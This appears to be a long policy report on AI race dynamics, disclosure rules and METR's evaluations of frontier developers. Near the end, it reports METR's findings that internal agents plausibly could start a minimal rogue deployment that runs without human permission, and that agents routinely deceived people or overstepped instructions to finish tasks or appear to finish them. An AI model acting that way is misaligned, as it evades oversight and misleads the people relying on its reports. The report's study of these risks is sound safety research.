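METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It redacted key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

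Readers can still examine the AECI scores, as dprkay (2026) did by redrawing METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. If there was a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, the pace afterwards was about 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier pace, which is lower than 1.9 but well within METR's range. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of unreleased models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, rule out a one-time jump as the full explanation.

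The cause is harder to check. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, points out that the pace of progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI coding assistants for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reasoning training about a year later.

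This is a serious alternative because it rests on public scores and explains why each company sped up once. It also fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. The two accounts differ on why Anthropic's progress was still fast a year later. METR attributes this mainly to AI, but Anthropic has redacted the reasons for that conclusion, according to Cotra. Readers can confirm that Anthropic's scores rose faster, but they have to trust METR's judgement for the 80% figure. They also have to trust METR's finding, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

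### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI automation is a plausible cause.

In April 2026 Anthropic said it was "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI. By August it was less sure. The public version of its risk report that month said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from other figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading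 indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, and the public wording hid how close the company was to its own threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold that serves as an early warning. The review therefore supports the report's conclusion about danger more than its statement about speed. A blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that one difficulty for Anthropic was that its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models.

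On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on the observed effects of its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the filing was about where the research is heading rather than about a single model.

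The filing is therefore evidence of what Anthropic expects, not a new measurement. Readers might also discount its claim of fast progress because the filing is meant for investors, who like to see fast progress. METR's estimate makes the claim more credible, although METR used Anthropic's data.

### Helping with research and doing it alone

A company could double its pace while its models were still unable to develop their successors alone, if people chose the ideas and AI quickly wrote and ran the experiments. Anthropic wrote in April 2026, in a passage that Kwa quotes, that its acceleration was mostly in engineering work and not in research judgement. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's findings, by autumn AI still could not make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

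Benchmarks provide little evidence about whether AI could take over choosing research ideas. Chan and colleagues point out that most of them test software engineering rather than coming up with research ideas or deciding which to pursue. They cite an early experiment in which AI predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. But picking the better of two ideas is a much smaller task than inventing a new training method.

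A team watching for recursive self-improvement would want to measure both a company's overall pace of progress and what its models can do without people. People would remain a bottleneck as long as models could not invent methods by themselves, even if progress kept speeding up. If models began to invent methods on their own, that bottleneck might disappear quickly, and past trends would become a poor guide to future progress.

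### What does one company's figure show about the race?

METR's assessment makes it fairly likely that at least one frontier developer, Anthropic, has sped up substantially, and that AI is now helping it do so. Rivals can buy or build similar tools, so Anthropic is probably not the only one to benefit. The effect on the race depends on how much the others have sped up, which the assessment doesn't show. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace and a rival that used to match that pace has not sped up at all, Anthropic gains almost 11 months of old-pace progress on that rival every year. If the rival has sped up equally, neither gains on the other, but outsiders have about half as much time to respond to both.

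The estimate of 1.4 doesn't fill this gap, because METR obtained it by adding other developers' models to its analysis without having the same internal data from those developers. According to nostalgebraist, an acceleration in 2024 put OpenAI ahead for a while, and a later one let Anthropic catch up and take the lead. An acceleration can therefore make a race closer before making it more unequal.

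Figures that companies choose to publish are hard to compare. OpenAI has released data on how much its researchers use AI. According to dprkay's reading of the graph, usage roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, when researchers at the 90th percentile were using about $7,500 worth a day. That measures an input to OpenAI's research, whereas AECI measures the output of Anthropic's. Heavy use of AI could mean fast progress or a lot of wasted computing.

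METR's figure also doesn't show whether safety work is keeping up. The plan was to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The doubling would be less worrying if safety research had sped up as much as capabilities research, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it has.

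To assess the whole race, outsiders would need the same measurement from every frontier developer over the same period. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some metrics confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. A total could show that the field was speeding up without exposing any company's methods, but it would hide one company pulling away from the rest, so the government would also have to look at each company's figures. Publishing the underlying evidence would let more people check it, but if Anthropic is right about what its redactions protect, publication would also help Anthropic's competitors go faster.

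## Does telling rivals more make a race safer or more dangerous?

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping competitors go faster. But information can change how competitors behave even if it doesn't help them build AI. A developer that learns its rival is just behind may cut its testing to stay ahead, while one that learns its rival is years behind can slow down without losing its lead. Game theorists have used simple models of races to work out which effect is stronger. The models show when openness makes a race safer, though they can't predict the probability of a real disaster.

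### When the fastest team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.9. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster hits every team.

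A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows both capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the laggard has to make up the difference by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth slightly less than s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

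(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 0.6. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the laggard, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win. At the same enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.5 or more could be completely safe, and two equal teams would take no precautions.

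These probabilities look extreme because the model assumes that a winner without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Comparisons between cases are more useful. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team could gain by cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

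| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or just add danger to a race it would have won anyway. This has little practical use, since developers test their own models and so know something about their capabilities.

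The choice between the last two columns is more realistic. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but any strong team would beat it, so it wins only when every team is weak. When teams know everyone's capability, the winner cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are strong. If µ is large, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so openness is more dangerous. If µ is small, nearly every team is weak enough to cut corners, and openness can be safer, as in the third row.

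Given this exception, Armstrong and colleagues overstate their result when they say that danger rises with knowledge. In the five-team row, sharing everyone's capabilities makes almost no difference. The more robust lesson is that a race becomes safer when teams learn that the leader is far ahead, and more dangerous when they learn that the lead is small.

### When luck matters too

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the slightest advantage guarantees victory, whereas real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but gave the weaker side a chance. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

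exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

Here m is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a higher score wins. Suppose two states are evenly matched and one cuts its safety level by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if m is 1, to 62% if m is 5, and to 73% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, that chance approaches 100%, its value in the earlier model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it is safer for both states to see each other's capability than to keep it secret, unless the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once m exceeds about 6. At that point, cutting safety by 0.1 raises an evenly matched state's chance of winning to about 65%. When luck plays a larger part, states that know they are evenly matched gain much less from cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful. Under secrecy,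 a weak state still suspects that it is behind and keeps taking risks.

They also let the loser cause a disaster, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* only the winner's safety level matters. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it invests less in it. With an enmity of 0.9, and winner and loser contributing equally to the risk, states that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose a safety level 45% lower than in the original model, unless the original level was already at its cap. This version fits AI better, since a developer can cause harm without winning, as OpenAI did when its models attacked Hugging Face.

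Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American planners already believed they were far behind and rushed to catch up. By 1961 they had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 long-range missiles, while the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet figures might have prevented the race, but this is doubtful because the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it knew it was ahead. Their example of two close rivals fits better. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority, but it launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in full public view in October 1957.

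Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as it becomes clearer how to succeed. In 1939–1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published their findings. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much better idea of what a bomb required, and the United States was soon spending heavily. If AI follows the same course, publishing exact comparisons between close rivals will become riskier as those rivals approach the most powerful systems. Outsiders will also most want the comparisons at that stage.

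### Knowing how careful a rival is

Both models describe what happens when rivals learn about each other's capability, but learning about each other's safety effort can have quite different effects. When the two teams have a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the laggard settles on a safety level of 0.2, which leaves it just short of winning and stops the leader from being more careful.

Now suppose the laggard can prove that it will keep its safety level at 0.8. The leader can then choose complete safety and still finish first, if ties go to the leader. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to zero, the leader's payoff rises from 0.4 to 1, and the laggard's rises from 0.2 to 0.5. But once the leader has chosen complete safety, the laggard could win by secretly dropping slightly below 0.8, which would raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. A press release about the laggard's high standards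 would therefore not change the leader's choice, and the leader would need evidence that did not rest on the laggard's word.

The timing of that evidence matters too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Risk appears when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. Each company sees the other's progress only after a delay, because developers use models internally before releasing them.

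If the risk is low enough, both companies race no matter how quickly they can observe each other. If it is high enough, they can hold each other to a safe pace even when each sees the other's progress only after a long delay. At risk levels in between, restraint lasts only if the delay is short and racing is still a believable response to cheating. Suppose the safe pace is 40% of full speed and a company can hide its progress for six months. It could race in secret and gain the equivalent of 3.6 months of full-speed progress on its rival before the rival could react. With a one-month delay, it would gain only 0.6 months.

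Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten this delay. They also assume that both companies know how large the risk is. A company that thought the risk was low could see prompt proof that its rival was going slowly as a chance to get ahead.

### Why a true warning may slow nobody down

Two developers may disagree about the risk because one has seen evidence that the other has not. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, considers two AI labs in this position. Each has a private system for detecting signs of danger and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

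The paper's first result is what it calls a hysteresis trap. Because the labs fear losing their place in the race, they demand so much evidence before acting that even compelling warnings don't produce coordinated safety work.

To illustrate, suppose each lab would lose 100 in a disaster, and safety projects at both labs would prevent it. A lab loses 10 by running its project, plus another 20 in lost position if its rival keeps racing. Both labs would be better off with a joint project whenever the risk was above 10%. But a lab that expected its rival to keep racing would act only if the risk was above 30%, even if its own project were enough to prevent the disaster. Both labs could therefore believe a warning that the risk was 20% and still do nothing. The race would then show hysteresis, meaning that labs already racing would need stronger evidence to stop than they would have needed not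 to start.

The paper's second result is that a lab can destroy trust in its warnings by disclosing selectively to make the danger look worse. A rival knows that the lab would benefit if the rival slowed down, so it may see even a true warning as a trick. Suppose there is a 10% chance of danger, and a lab always issues a warning when it finds danger but also issues an exaggerated one half the time when it finds none. A rival that receives a warning should then put the chance of danger at only 18%. If the rival could detect nine out of ten exaggerated warnings, it should put the chance at 69% after a warning that passed its checks.

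This is why the paper finds that warnings are most credible when the receiving lab is close to being able to verify the evidence. A lab with a large lead would probably see new dangers first, but its rivals would be least able to check them. A small lead makes warnings easier to check, but it also increases the pressure to ignore them. A lab could improve its credibility by choosing its tests in advance and sharing all the results, including the reassuring ones.

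A rival could also fully believe a warning and speed up because of it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can prove it has found a dangerous capability. Advanced labs are more likely to find such capabilities, so the warning also suggests the sender is ahead. In one of the paper's numerical examples, 61% of public warnings cause the rival to accelerate. Labs with a valuable lead have more to lose from this, so they publish 18% of their dangerous findings, compared with 28% for other labs.

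Adding a confidential channel for warning the people who can fix the problem, such as software companies that need to patch their products, cuts the share of public warnings that trigger acceleration to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible because defenders, unlike rivals, need details of the danger.

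Ding also finds that rewarding labs for warnings can increase the total risk. In this model, a lab that warns only to prevent an accident weighs that benefit against the danger of a faster rival, so its warnings reduce the total risk. If the reward is large enough, a lab will warn even when the rival's response does more harm than the warning prevents.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A competitor might see even a true warning that way. Ding notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that news of progress can redirect a rival's work. OpenAI reported starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics,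 within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The most dangerous response to a warning would be for a rival to believe in the progress but doubt the danger.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the loser gets almost nothing. It predicts that a limited disaster would do little to slow the race unless governments responded with liability rules or something else that changed the payoffs. A developer that trusted its own safety work more than its rival's might even speed up. These predictions depend heavily on the winner taking nearly everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies keep earning money until a disaster occurs, and greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain.

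### Inspections that reveal too much

States have long faced a related problem with weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that an agreement needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal. Often no inspection can do both.

For example, suppose a state would gain 3 by secretly building a banned weapon and lose 2 if inspectors caught it. Cheating is worthwhile unless inspectors would catch it at least 60% of the time. If the inspecting side would be tempted to attack once inspections were thorough enough to catch 50% of cheating, no agreement is possible. If a procedure that hid the location of air defences raised that threshold to 80%, inspections that caught between 60% and 80% of cheating would work.

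Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why inspections failed in Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed the weapons. But that office also protected Saddam, who lived in the palaces, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the war would not have happened. Nobody can test that claim, but the case shows that refusing inspections can be poor evidence of cheating. An AI developer that turns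 away inspectors might be protecting its training methods.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Spies could easily see a battleship being built, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and only intrusive checks would have revealed it. Britain opposed such checks partly because they would have exposed how little war material it had. A large AI computing site resembles a battleship because it is big and slow to build, but its chips are more like the aircraft factories, since the same chips can serve customers or train a more powerful model.

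Better inspection methods can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. Their 1987 treaty allowed the use of a sensor outside a missile factory to detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Engineers are trying to develop similar checks for AI chips. However, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that small satellites and AI can improve both the monitoring of an agreement and espionage.

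### Which information calms a race?

The case for sharing evidence is strongest when the evidence is about safety effort or compliance with an agreed limit. Such evidence removes one reason to cut corners, the fear that a rival is already doing so. It has to arrive quickly, and rivals must be able to trust it without learning how to copy the work or where to attack. Rivals must also prefer shared restraint to getting ahead, because evidence alone can't solve a prisoner's dilemma.

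Learning about each other's capabilities is more likely to calm competitors when the gap between them is large or when luck plays a big part in who wins. Sharing comparisons of the leading American companies, which may be close in capability, is therefore riskier than sharing proof that a feared foreign project is far behind. Rivals can already test each other's released models, so the sensitive information is mostly about unreleased ones. A government or evaluator could receive that information in confidence and check it for signs of danger without telling each company exactly where the others stand.

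Evidence of danger is most useful when other developers can test it and don't expect to fall behind if they act on it. A warning that people need to protect themselves is worth sharing with them even if rivals may respond badly, but it doesn't need to include the sender's benchmark scores.

This advice comes from simplified models. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team agrees on how dangerous carelessness is, whereas real developers disagree. They also treat safety purely as a disadvantage, although customers may pay more for a reliable AI system. Both their model and that of Emery-Xu and colleagues hold capabilities fixed, so a team can't improve by copying what a rival discloses. This may make openness look safer than it is.

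A larger omission is that only the competitors learn anything in both models, which may make openness look more dangerous than it is. In reality, a legislature that learned of a close race could fine companies for cutting corners, and customers or investors could demand more testing. Neither model can show whether these benefits would outweigh the danger of telling rivals how close they are. That depends largely on who receives the information and whether they have the power to act on it.

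## What must developers disclose, and who combines it into one picture?

An outsider judging the whole race would want to know six things about every frontier developer: what its unreleased models can do, how it uses them internally, how much compute it has, how much AI is speeding up its research, how much effort it puts into safety, and when it plans a much larger training run. The information would have to cover the same dates, because each item is easier to interpret alongside the others. A cut in testing, for example, is more worrying if a rival has just started a larger training run. Under the law as of December 2026, some officials get some of this information, and the public gets much less.

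### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States and says it is milder than a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, which have passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

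When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

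SB 53 also covers models that outsiders can't use. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) lists regular reporting to the state among the law's key points. The law has separate requirements for serious incidents and whistleblowers.

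Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York followed it closely. New York's RAISE Act, after amendments agreed with the state's governor, has the same revenue threshold as SB 53 and similar duties, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish an annual report. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

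The European Union's AI Act also covers smaller models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The Commission's AI Office can also demand technical documents, which must state how much compute the training used. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

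Much of the detail is in a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and, normally before releasing a model in the EU, a report on that model. The report covers what the model can do, why the company considers the risk acceptable, and how the company uses the model to develop other models. The framework includes the company's estimate of when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. The public gets summaries at most. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds it.

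For a big company, the European penalties are far larger than the American ones. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The EU's maximum for that developer would be $1.5 billion.

US federal policy relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report quarterly on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters, including any planned for the next six months. METR's *Response to Bureau of Industry and Security proposed reporting requirements* (2024) welcomed the "critical visibility" the government would gain into training plans, safety tests and security, and expected the rule to affect few organisations, if any. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal, and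 the rule never took effect. Two months later, METR's *AI action plan comment* asked the new administration to prepare for mandatory reporting of large training runs and to measure how far leading developers had automated their research.

In 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge doesn't settle which facts the evaluators will see or what they may publish.

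The table compares the six items with the duties in California and the EU. It leaves out New York because its law largely repeats California's.

| What an outsider needs | California's SB 53 | The EU's AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Only through risk summaries sent to the state | In a confidential report, usually just before release |
| Internal use | Risk summaries, usually every three months | Use in developing other models, in the same report |
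| Compute | No figure | Training compute for each model, on request |
| Research acceleration | No figure | No figure |
| Safety effort | A description of methods | A description of methods |
| Planned scale-ups | Nothing | Notice at 10²⁵ operations, and estimated dates for the next risk tier |

Every leading model now passes 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's notice shows that another one is coming but not whether it will be twice or twenty times as large as the last. The most informative disclosure on acceleration so far is Anthropic's announcement, in a filing for investors, that it had met its own threshold. That filing was made under securities rules that penalise misleading statements, not under AI law.

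### Would these reports reveal growing pressure?

Suppose a developer learns that its main rival will release a model in six weeks, and cuts its own testing from 40 days to 25. Under California's law, the developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments, but not how long the tests took. Its quarterly summary would cover the dangers of internal use, which might not have changed. The EU's AI Office might receive a detailed description of the tests. An official would still need the developer's previous report and the rival's release date to notice anything odd, and no rule requires anyone to compare them.

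California's rule about changed frameworks, part of SB 53, works better when a framework makes specific promises. If a developer had promised 40 days of testing and wanted to do less, it would have to publish the weaker promise and justify it. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy was informative for the same reason, and the rule makes such evidence available from every large developer. But a developer that had promised only "appropriate" testing could cut its testing without changing its framework. SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less.

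The estimated dates in the EU's code are probably the best data for detecting competitive pressure. If three companies all moved their dates earlier soon after a fourth released an impressive model, they may well have been reacting to it. The AI Office would still have to rule out better research tools as the cause and account for each company defining its own risk tiers.

The California Legislature recognised the limits of disclosure in *California SB 53* (2025). Its findings state an intent to increase transparency, but add that "collective safety will depend in part on" the care developers take. The law provides for examining that care one developer at a time. The Legislature also accepted that smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, which may require further legislation. State projects are even harder to reach. The EU's Act,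 for example, exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Who should see what?

Publishing all six items would fully inform outsiders, but a close race may become more dangerous when competitors learn how close it is. Tiered disclosure is a compromise in which developers tell the public some facts, trusted evaluators more, and a government the facts that would be dangerous if they spread.

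In June 2025, METR proposed that developers share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do, even if they never release those models, according to *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, PulseAugur's summary of METR's post. If publishing a fact would be too risky, developers could share it with government bodies, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary.

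A later proposal, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, sets out what the public most needs to know about AI systems escaping human control. It has three parts:

- **Alignment** is about whether models pursue the aims their developers intend. Evaluators would study a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might be hiding evidence of worse problems.
- **Control** is about whether AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, could do serious harm inside the company without anyone catching them.
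- **Acceleration** is about how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities.

Developers would work with METR to produce this evidence and publish it. That would help with internal use, acceleration and part of safety effort. But a developer could answer all these questions without revealing when it would start its next big training run, or whether a rival's plans had affected the date.

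An earlier METR post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), argues that developers should disclose how they plan to make decisions about scaling up, though they need not share everything about their models. Rivals would then learn the rule a company follows but not its schedule. An evaluator with access to the schedule could check whether the company had followed the rule.

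Disclosure can also reward developers for not looking for problems, a drawback METR has acknowledged. Suppose companies A and B have identical models. A runs 20 tests for dangerous behaviour and reports two serious problems, while B runs five and reports none. A reader who counted problems would wrongly conclude that B's model was safer. Requiring both companies to run the same tests, or to list the dangers they didn't test for, would remove most of B's advantage. SB 53 leaves some of that advantage in place, because it requires a summary of any assessment of internal use but lets the developer largely decide what to assess.

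METR also accepted that disclosure could leak competitive information, which Anthropic gives as a reason for relying on evaluators. Anthropic regards compute and training information as commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Methods for measuring loss-of-control risk aren't settled, Cotra argues, so an evaluator's verdict depends on difficult judgements that other scientists should be able to check. Publishing the evidence would also let companies copy one another's safety methods, which they can't easily do now because public reports leave out the practical details. It would bring in scientists who don't profit from faster AI development, and help readers tell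 a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra reports that people have tried exchanging evidence privately between companies instead and found it very difficult.

Cotra complained in *Total research transparency would be nice* (July 2026) that evaluators must show in advance that each fact they want to publish is closely connected to misalignment. In such a young science, people often don't know which facts will turn out to matter. If companies published their research by default, deciding what the rules should be and enforcing them would be much easier.

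Cotra's case is strong for safety methods, because a rival that copies them becomes safer, but weaker for training methods, which would help a rival catch up and make the race closer. Some information can be split between the tiers. For example, a company could publish the percentage of its compute that goes to safety research and disclose its total compute only to an evaluator. Outsiders could then see whether the share was falling without learning how much compute the company had.

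### A secret shared with one government

A recent discovery about encryption shows how the government tier can work. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that some of the encryption used on the internet has mathematical flaws. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries. They told the public to move quickly to newer encryption standards that rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

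The encryption flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI say their models found are a good case for telling only a government, because attackers could use the details and most defenders don't need them. But the public had trouble judging how serious the problem was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, in its own statement, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, since a significant threat need not be immediate, but outsiders don't have the evidence to check.

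The withheld timelines would also help show how close the race is. If both companies had found the same weakness within days of each other, their unreleased models would probably be close in ability. A gap of six months would suggest that one company was well ahead. Officials who knew the dates could make this comparison, but the public and other governments could not.

### One report on four companies

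The main attempt to assess several developers together is METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. METR could also read the reasoning the models wrote out while working on a problem.

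The companies told METR about their monitoring systems and privately reported some of the incidents in its analysis. METR also relied on information about how the models were built, and on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. Readers have to trust those statements. METR had more direct evidence about Anthropic's monitoring, because a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company testing that monitoring.

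METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then approve which non-public evidence went into the public report, but had no editorial control over that report, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement.

METR mainly asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

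The supporting evidence was mixed. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied.

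METR's report improved on assessments of a single model at its public release by covering what was happening inside the companies, including their use of unreleased models. METR thinks evaluators could repeat this kind of assessment periodically. But the first report covers February and March 2026, so by December its evidence is about nine months old, which is a long time when models are improving quickly.

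The report also provides little evidence about the race itself. Its conclusions cover AI companies as a group and suggest that four competitors faced a similar danger at the same time, which no single company's risk report could have established. But they don't show whether any of the four had become less careful because of the others.

### What companies can leave out

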